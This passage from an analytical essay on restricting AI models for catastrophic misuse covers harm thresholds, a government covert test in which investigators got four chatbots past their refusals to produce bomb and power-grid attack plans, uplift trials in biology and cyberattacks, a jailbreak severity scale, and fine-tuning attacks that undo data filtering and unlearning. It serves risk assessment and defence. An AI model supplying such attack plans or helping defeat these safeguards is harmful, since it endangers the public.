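The thresholds also differ in how probable the harm must be. California requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the EU counts actual or reasonably foreseeable effects. Anthropic's thresholds refer to weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and OpenAI's refer to what a model could do.

"Could" is a very weak word. A model that explains how railway signals work could help someone cause a crash, and so could a library book. If a mere possibility were enough, the second premise would be true of nearly everything, so it wouldn't distinguish one model from another.

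Requiring that the harm be likely would exclude the worst cases. Suppose one piece of knowledge has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to an attack that kills 100 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to one that kills a million. Each causes ten deaths on average. Only the second could cause a national disaster, and that is extremely unlikely. Someone might still worry more about the second, because a country can keep functioning after 100 deaths, whereas an attack that kills a million people would overwhelm its hospitals and perhaps its government.

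The second premise should therefore be about the size of the harm, provided there is a believable route from the item to the disaster. A route isn't believable if the attacker would also need a great deal of luck, stolen equipment and the help of a foreign army. The likelihood of the harm belongs in the fifth premise, with the benefits and drawbacks. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), government AI institutes, and developers in their reports, now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. That supports the claim that a believable route exists for those three kinds of attack, but doesn't show that any of them is probable.

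### Sorting the hard cases

One way to sort dangerous items is to ask what limits the damage once an attacker has used them.

Very little may limit the harm from a contagious pathogen, because the disease spreads from person to person without further effort from whoever released it. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so help with making a pathogen of that kind meets every line in the table that has a figure. Some biological weapons don't spread this way. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. A tester therefore needs to know which kind of biological agent a model can help with.

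An unknown flaw in widely used software can also do damage in many places at once, because an attacker can reuse the same code against every copy of the program. NotPetya, malicious software released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion, which is ten times California's figure but well below OpenAI's. A flaw belongs on the national scale if an attacker can exploit it over the internet and take control of hospital or bank computers, but not if it only crashes a photo editor, however many people use the program. The number of installed copies sets an upper limit on the damage, and a quick repair can keep the actual damage far below it.

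A break in common encryption would be worse than almost any single flaw. Banks, governments and software makers rely on the same few mathematical methods to keep messages secret and to prove that a message is genuine. If a model found a fast way to defeat one of them, criminals could impersonate a bank or forge a software update, and spies could read years of encrypted messages they had recorded. Repair would be slow because engineers would have to replace the method itself in an enormous number of systems. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for replacing the methods that a future quantum computer might break. Such a discovery would surely do harm on a national scale, even though it fits California's definition badly because it might kill nobody directly and its damage would be spread over countless separate incidents.

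An attack on one electrical substation usually causes only regional harm. In December 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for several days. An outage like that can kill people who depend on medical equipment, but the rest of the country kept its electricity. A method for bringing down the grid across several states would be a separate piece of dangerous knowledge, and evidence that a model can plan an attack on one substation isn't evidence that it can supply such a method.

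A car bomb normally damages one place. The attacker needs new materials and a new vehicle for each attack, and risks arrest every time. But a car bomb can still kill a great many people, and a government test in 2026 made it the best-known example of a chatbot helping to plan violence.

### The government's test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published the results of a covert test. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to look into how people might misuse commercial AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that the GAO and its internal experts chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb that would kill or injure large numbers of people, and an attack on the power grid that would damage the economy. The investigators randomly assigned the four most-used platforms as of April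 2026 (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) to the scenarios, two to each. They used the consumer models available that spring: Claude 4, the GPT-5 series, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.

The investigators posed as ordinary users, and the developers did not know about the test. All four platforms refused at first. The investigators bypassed their safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO withheld its prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

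Both bomb plans involved a vehicle at a specific building in a major city, one a hotel and the other a convention centre. Both grid plans named particular substations. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. The GAO called the plans largely viable.

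In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged some problems with the grid plans but described the bomb plans as "free of hallucinations", meaning free of false or invented statements. This seems too generous. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and that date probably came from a bomb plan, since only the bomb plans appear to have given exact dates. Other answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

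The platforms' later reactions were not very reassuring either. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

The test used only one scenario per platform. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between platforms. The test also did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so it can't show what they added. For safety, the investigators modified some of their checks and left some instructions untested.

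It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these contributions. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That reply supports the first premise, that a model can supply something dangerous, but supplying useful information is much less than supplying a whole plan.

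The tested models were already old when the report came out. OpenAI gave the requests behind 325 of the answers to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. The GAO did not independently verify the results. Repeating old requests is also an easier test for the model than a live exchange with a person who can change his approach after each refusal.

### Whether a plan for one bombing is national-scale knowledge

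The GAO concluded that malicious actors carrying out the plans could have caused "grave harm to the security and economy of the country". This goes beyond what the test can support because, as IBTimes UK notes, the agency assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. A bomb squad commander can confirm that a device would explode, but that doesn't show how many people would die or how the country would cope.

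Death tolls from past bombings vary enormously. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, while the one beneath New York's World Trade Center killed six in 1993. ASIS International (2026) reports that the man behind the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT to find guidance on explosives. He was the only person who died. Someone who treats Oklahoma City as the typical result of a bomb plan will greatly overestimate the harm.

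If a model helped someone carry out another Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, SB 53 would probably not treat the model as a catastrophic risk. The deaths would far exceed the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but a conventional bomb is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a person, not the model acting without human oversight, would have carried out the attack. The law would, however, treat a model as a catastrophic risk if it gave expert help with a nerve agent that killed 60 people. This distinction is hard to defend if the purpose is to count victims, but it makes more sense if legislators wanted to single out weapons whose worst cases are far worse than a bomb's.

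A serious argument for treating a bomb plan as national-scale knowledge is that terrorists choose their targets to frighten a whole country, and one bombing can change how millions of people travel and what their government spends on security. These effects are real, but they depend heavily on how the public and politicians respond. If such effects were enough to make a harm national, almost any well-publicized murder could count as a national disaster, and the second premise would rule out very little.

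A better argument is that the dangerous item is the chatbot's ability to plan attacks, not any single plan. A chatbot that can plan an attack on one hotel can presumably plan attacks on others for anyone who gets past its safeguards. Under the rule that all the harm from the same item counts together, the total includes the harm from every bombing this ability makes possible. If it led to five extra bombings a year that killed 20 people each, 100 people would die every year, and several hundred within a few years.

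That could justify a strong response, but the case for one requires an estimate of how many people would carry out a bombing with the model's help but could not without it. The GAO test doesn't provide that number. Unlike a software attack, each bombing needs another person willing to commit murder and able to obtain the materials, so the total can't grow merely because the chatbot has millions of users.

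A viable plan for one bombing could help someone kill many people, but on present evidence it would usually not lead to a disaster on the national scale. A developer has good reason to refuse requests for such a plan, block them with a classifier and suspend the accounts of people who keep trying. These measures do little harm to honest users, because few of them need help with a car bomb. Taking a general-purpose model away from everyone would require evidence of a greater danger, such as an ability that would produce many successful attacks or a single attack far worse than those in the GAO's plans.

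## Uplift: what a model adds to what people could do without it

The GAO's test could not show what the chatbots added to an ordinary internet search. The case for restriction needs that comparison because its third premise is that the model adds something to what people can already get. A developer can't establish that premise just by demonstrating what its model can do.

### Difference and ratio

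Numerically, uplift is someone's chance of succeeding with the model minus their chance of succeeding without it. If a thief has a 3% chance of breaking into a bank on his own and a 10% chance with a model's help, the uplift is 7 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers use the word mainly for gains that might create or increase a risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable gain.

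Studies often report a ratio instead of a difference. The thief's chance of success rises by a factor of about 3.3, which sounds more dramatic than 7 percentage points. The ratio and the difference can also rank two dangers in opposite orders, as in these invented cases.

| Attack | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
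| Forging a central bank's payment orders | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0009 points | 0.009 |
| Breaking into a small firm's email | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 200 |

The model makes the forgery ten times more likely, but the difference between the success rates with and without the model is a better guide to how many more attacks will succeed. That difference is far larger for the email break-ins. The size of the harm matters too. If a forgery costs $100 billion and an email break-in costs $50,000, then over a thousand attempts at each, the model adds about $900 million in expected losses from forgery and $10 million from email. Forgery is the bigger danger, but only because each one does so much damage.

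Sometimes the baseline is too low to measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, took figures from a database of past plots. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, attackers used the agent in 23, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Measuring uplift as a ratio is useless when the baseline is zero, because any success would be an infinite increase.

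A model might also increase the number of attempts. Someone who would have given up on a textbook after one chapter may carry on if the model answers his questions. Trials usually miss this effect because the organizers recruit the participants and often pay them to keep going.

### Novices, experts and states

The same model gives different people different amounts of uplift. Suppose it can turn a known flaw in payment software into a working attack. An amateur who could never have written the attack now has some chance of robbing a bank. A professional criminal could have written it in a week, so the model may hardly change his chance of robbing any one bank, but if it does the work in an hour, he can try many more banks. An intelligence service with hundreds of skilled staff might gain even less against a single target, but it could still use the model to run more operations at once.

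For skilled users, much of the uplift is that they can work faster and do more. A trial that gives everyone one task and plenty of time will not detect this gain.

Gupta and colleagues left experts out of their trial. They argue that experts can already plan an attack, and that under most developers' policies the test is whether a model enables people who could not plan one before. This is reasonable for well-known weapons but much less convincing for a new weapon, which no expert yet knows how to make. They also say that including experts would inflate the measured effect. This argument is weak, because a controlled trial would compare experts who have the model with experts who do not, and their existing skill would raise both groups' scores.

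It also treats expertise as all or nothing. Someone with a doctorate in a neighbouring field may be an expert at some steps of a project and a beginner at others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that such people may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They may also get more from a model than a complete beginner, because they can tell when an answer is wrong.

### The marginal risk framework

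In 2024, people who worried about open-weight models often pointed out that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. To make such disputes easier to settle, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what society already faces from older technology, closed models or some other reference point. The framework works equally well for closed models.

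1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth steps make marginal risk broader than uplift. A model might make someone much better at writing fraudulent emails, but if spam filters catch the new emails as easily as the old ones, few additional people will lose money.

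Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies did not show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. This is a fair standard for someone who wants to restrict a model, but an incomplete study is not evidence that the model is safe.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through the example of automated search for software flaws, which attackers and defenders had both done for years. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk to be low. That judgment is now out of date, since models have become far better at finding flaws. The sixth step is still useful, because it records the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers,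 and readers in 2026 can check whether that still holds. A restriction that shut out defenders along with attackers could make that assumption false.

People who use the framework have to choose the baseline themselves. They could compare an open-weight release with no release, or with a closed release whose safeguards sometimes fail. The second comparison will show a smaller added risk, because some attackers would have got past the safeguards anyway. Both comparisons are honest, but people who use different ones may argue for a long time without noticing that their baselines differ.

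### Anthropic's jailbreak scale and Log4Shell

The choice of baseline has practical effects in a four-part draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic published after it restored Fable 5 to users. The company wanted to give developers and governments a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is.

| Part | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
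| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can already do it | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many tasks and targets it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the jailbreak into a working attack | The user needs great skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
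| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more severe than the one below. Anthropic's staff may raise the result if they think it is too low, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in common software, but they may not lower it. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

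Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that a great many programs use to record what they do. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers take control of vulnerable servers across the internet.

Two of Anthropic's examples imagine that someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and uses it to find the Log4Shell flaw when no other tool can. The attacker could not have got this help elsewhere, so capability gain is above zero and the other three parts of the score count too. The jailbreak scores zero for breadth if it unlocks only this one flaw, and gets full marks for discoverability if anyone can find the technique on a public forum.

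The third example imagines a jailbreak that makes a present-day model find the same flaw. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and takes a single prompt. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, and the score falls only because other tools can now find the flaw.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers, aiming to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It treats searches for flaws that other tools can find as low-risk, but still blocks many of them as a safety margin. Fable 5 might therefore refuse a bank engineer's request this year and allow it next year just because a rival's model has improved.

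This seems sensible for software. The scanners that made the model's help useless to attackers, and so reduced Log4Shell's score to zero, also showed defenders which servers to repair. Other fields may not have that benefit. In biology, ten public models might all explain how to make the same pathogen. An eleventh would add almost nothing for an attacker, but the first ten would not have given anyone a vaccine. Restricting a model with a capability gain of zero would therefore achieve little, even though people may still be in danger.

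### A baseline that rises with every release

Measuring each model against the latest alternatives may hide a growing danger. Suppose an amateur using the tools of 2023 has a 1% chance of breaking into a hospital's network. Developers then build ten models, one after another, and each adds 3 percentage points to that chance. Each developer compares its model with the previous one, reports a small uplift and releases the model. After the tenth release, the amateur's chance is 31%, although no developer has reported an uplift of more than 3 points.

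Some baselines already work this way. Gupta and colleagues compared developers' safety policies and found that Meta's baseline includes "existing AI" as well as textbooks and the internet, and that Amazon measures uplift against publicly available research and tools.

The best reply is that a decision about a single model should rest on the small number, which is what that model adds. If free models already give the amateur a 28% chance, withholding the tenth model prevents only the last 3 points and cannot bring back the conditions of 2023. A government that withdrew the tenth model because of the whole 30-point rise would overestimate how much safety the withdrawal could provide.

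But the total is the right number for other decisions. A law that applied to every developer could have prevented all ten steps, so all 30 points are a fair measure of such a law. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security should also look at the total, because its attackers have every earlier model too. Developers could reduce confusion by reporting two figures, one against the best tools attackers can get now and one against a fixed baseline without AI.

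The baseline should also include only models that the attackers in question can use. A closed model with effective safeguards should not count just because it exists. If it did, two developers could each excuse a release by pointing to the other's model, even though no attacker could get help from either.

### Early trials in biology

Most controlled trials of uplift have been about biology. Gupta and colleagues summarize two well-known early ones from 2024. The research organization RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from around summer 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half experts and half students, with either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically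 significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are old. Even at the time, a trial with 15 teams was too small to rule out a moderate effect, so its failure to find uplift was weak evidence that there was none.

### Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of model behind a chatbot.

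The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All participants could use the ordinary web. Half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers taught safety but not laboratory technique. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out for themselves how to complete a series of tasks modelled on making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

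Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). From these figures alone, the models appear to have made no difference or to have slightly hindered participants.

But the trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with models did better on more detailed measurements. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

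After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means their analysis gives a 95% probability that the true factor lies in that range. If a novice has a 10% chance of completing a task without a model, the central estimate puts the chance with a model at 14%, and the interval runs from about 7% to 26%.

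This estimate uses the data better than the headline result does, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less. It also covers only individual tasks. Nobody in the trial had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so the result doesn't show how likely a novice would be to make a weapon.

During the trial, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

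### Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial

In the same month, a trial of computer-based work pointed the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had a technical background, did coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

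Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models raised novices' average score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This overstates the result a little, because 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. These numbers all describe the same result, but each could give a very different impression if it were the only one reported.

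The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, not a meaningful difference. Everyone had received the scientific paper the task relied on, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the searching that a model would have helped with. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result shouldn't be given much weight. Still, it suggests that one good document can help people without a model enough that a model provides no uplift.

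### Why the two trials seem to disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work in a laboratory. A large part of the reason is probably that laboratory work also takes manual skill. A novice can submit a model's correct answer to a written test, but in a laboratory he still has to keep cells alive for weeks, and a good explanation of how to handle them does not make him able to do it.

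However, the models also failed to help novices with the parts of the laboratory trial that involved no manual work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as if the others had failed at the manual work.

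In fact, many had ordered both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of all 56. So bad advice may have caused many of the failures that people had blamed on lack of practice. This doesn't prove that better advice would have doubled the success rate, since the people who chose wrongly might also have been clumsier in the laboratory.

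How people asked for help probably mattered too, since participants in the laboratory had to describe their problems themselves instead of pasting in a written question. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on poor prompts than 2026 models do.

The trials are compatible because they measured different skills and the interval in the laboratory trial is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. Neither is a good guide to what happens when a novice uses a current model in a laboratory.

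### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they think a new laboratory trial might find greater uplift. No such trial seems to have appeared yet, and there is some reason not to assume that it would find greater uplift. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can plan the copying and joining of DNA, GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of the tasks that required a complete laboratory protocol. Even with ten attempts at each, it left 14 of the 50 unsolved. An experienced biologist would often catch its errors, which again suggests that experts may benefit more than novices.

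The largest recent trial with human participants, by Gupta and colleagues, involved 527 people and an unreleased model, which they did not name. Most participants had taken a college course in the relevant science but had no degree in it. They wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, or for smuggling nuclear material. Some used a search engine and some used the model. Others wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing how the participants had produced them.

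Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It had to meet both criteria for new plans and for revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological plans did. Amazon then trained the model to handle requests for such plans more safely and updated its content filter. In a repeat of the test, the uplift was below the threshold.

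This trial shows why the first and third premises need separate evidence. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, but the model did not produce material uplift in either field, because the plans people wrote with it were not clearly better than those people wrote with a search engine. A tester who had looked only at the model's answers would have concluded that it was much more dangerous.

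The standard may be too strict. A model that greatly improved existing plans but didn't help start one would not have met it, even though a real attacker might already have a plan. The chemical plans showed some improvement of this kind in their practical arrangements. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are only experts' opinions of what would have happened.

### Uplift in cyberattacks

Testers can measure more of a cyberattack directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from scouting the network to controlling it. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model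 would probably succeed less often against a well-defended company.

The test had no human control group, and the uplift it implies depends on who uses the model. An amateur has almost no chance of completing 32 such steps alone. If he could get the model and run it as well as the testers did, it would raise his chance of taking over an undefended network by close to 30 percentage points. A skilled team could probably take over the same network without a model, so the model would mainly save them time.

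Developers' reports of real misuse are another kind of evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included false findings. State-backed groups were breaking into companies long before they had AI, so the case is better evidence that a model can help them attack more targets than that it can help them break into targets they couldn't reach before.

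Anthropic's next report, in September 2026, covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the company says that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that a lone individual can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. If true, this would be a large uplift for novices. But the company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't tell from them how often such attacks succeed. They also can't tell from a case report what the same person would have managed with other tools.

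The report also described attempts at biological research that could have contributed to weapons. In one, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would have changed how easily the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and how well it evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company accepted that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus, so the case does not prove that anyone was planning an attack.

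Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a large covert campaign to copy a model's abilities into another model. Reports of misuse show that some people want to use models for harm, which no trial with recruited volunteers can show. But the reports are a poor measure of how much the newest models would help those people, partly because so few of the attackers had used one.

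### The claim about well-resourced attackers

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The trials with human participants provide very little support for this claim about skilled groups with money and equipment. The two 2026 trials by Hong and Zhang and their colleagues tested novices with models from 2025. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts, and none of the three trials tested Mythos 5.

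The claim rests on Anthropic's judgment of what its model can do. In an August statement quoted by Hindustan Times, the company said that Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give practical support on others. A model that is better than an expert at a task could plausibly help a team of experts, though it seems less likely to help a novice who can't tell good advice from bad.

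The gain from a model depends on whether the tasks it helps with were holding the team back. A well-funded group can hire another specialist or repeat a failed experiment. If its real difficulty is growing enough of an organism or hiding a laboratory, better answers to hard biology questions may not improve its chances much. A direct test would give experienced teams a harmless project of similar difficulty, let half of them use the model, and compare their success and the time they took. Such a trial would be expensive, so it might be more practical to start by studying the teams' ordinary projects.

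Anthropic was more guarded in September. According to ABC News, it said that its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain". Anthropic was saying only that it can no longer rule out such help, whereas the June statement was that the model can provide it. The weaker claim may be enough to justify withholding the unsafeguarded model from the public while testing continues. Anyone relying on the stronger claim would need to show how much faster or more often skilled teams succeed with the model than without it.

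## Ways to restrict a model and whom each one stops

Restricting a model may achieve nothing, even if the model would give attackers a great deal of help. The fourth premise of the case for restriction is that the measure would keep the dangerous item from people who would misuse it, for long enough to matter. Whether this is true depends on who those people are. An amateur may give up after one refusal, while a criminal gang may keep trying for weeks, and an intelligence service may try to steal the model itself.

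### Leaving dangerous texts out of training

A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the data before training a model. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train away a refusal or switch off a classifier, but will find it harder to teach the model what it never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted the models to know none of the biology in the WMDP question set but to be otherwise normal.

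The filter had two stages. First, a program checked every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90% of the documents had too few of them to cause concern and went straight into the training data. Then a small classifier picked which of the rest to remove, so that a harmless news story about a pathogen could stay. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

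The filter worked well on the knowledge it targeted. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options and guess, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They did not do noticeably worse on tests of unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred.

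However, a model that has never learned a subject can still read about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Someone could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine to look up what it lacks. The researchers reply that this person could also search directly, so the model would probably add little. That reply is good when one short passage contains the answer, but weaker when the answer is scattered across 200 papers, because a model might read and combine them much faster than a person could.

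Ten thousand steps is also a small obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the texts is harder, since even the harmless WMDP material was expensive to develop, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

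Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights to predict the properties of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. These models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the loss was greater in larger models. But the missing data were easy to get, and further training on them restored the lost performance for about $80 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones.

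So filtering may stop an amateur, or anyone else who can't gather the missing material or doesn't know how to train a model. It would hardly slow a well-equipped laboratory that already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents. It would do much less to limit a model's skill at breaking into software, because a developer can't remove every text about programming from the training data of a model that is supposed to write programs.

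### Removing knowledge after training

A developer may discover a dangerous ability only after the model is finished. Retraining from scratch would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from an existing model, which they call unlearning.

One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal activity but harmless material does not. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models trained this way failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, a result that filtering can't achieve.

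Knowledge removed by unlearning tends to come back. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking soon stopped working when they trained the models further on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. A company that adapted such a model to its own records might accidentally undo the safeguard. Filtered models did not have this problem. The researchers think that a model's knowledge is hard to change deeply after training, and that methods applied then often only make it harder to reach. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) adds that unlearning might damage related knowledge, which in biology could include a good deal of medicine.

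Unlearning is therefore a poor way to make an open-weight model safe against anyone able to train it. It may be more useful in a closed model, whose users can't alter the weights. Combining it with filtering resisted several kinds of attack better than either method alone. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

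Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. Filtering alone would produce only the public version.

### Refusals and classifiers

Most closed models keep their dangerous knowledge, and developers rely on refusals and classifiers to stop people from getting at it. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic built classifiers for Fable 5 that cover cybersecurity, biological research, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Anthropic has published the four classes that the cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into.

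| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant, covering up a break-in | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, turning a flaw into a working attack, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
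| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, studying logs, teaching | Allow |

Even requests in the prohibited class have some use for defenders, who may, for instance, imitate the way a thief smuggles data out of a network to test their alarms. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than they help defenders.

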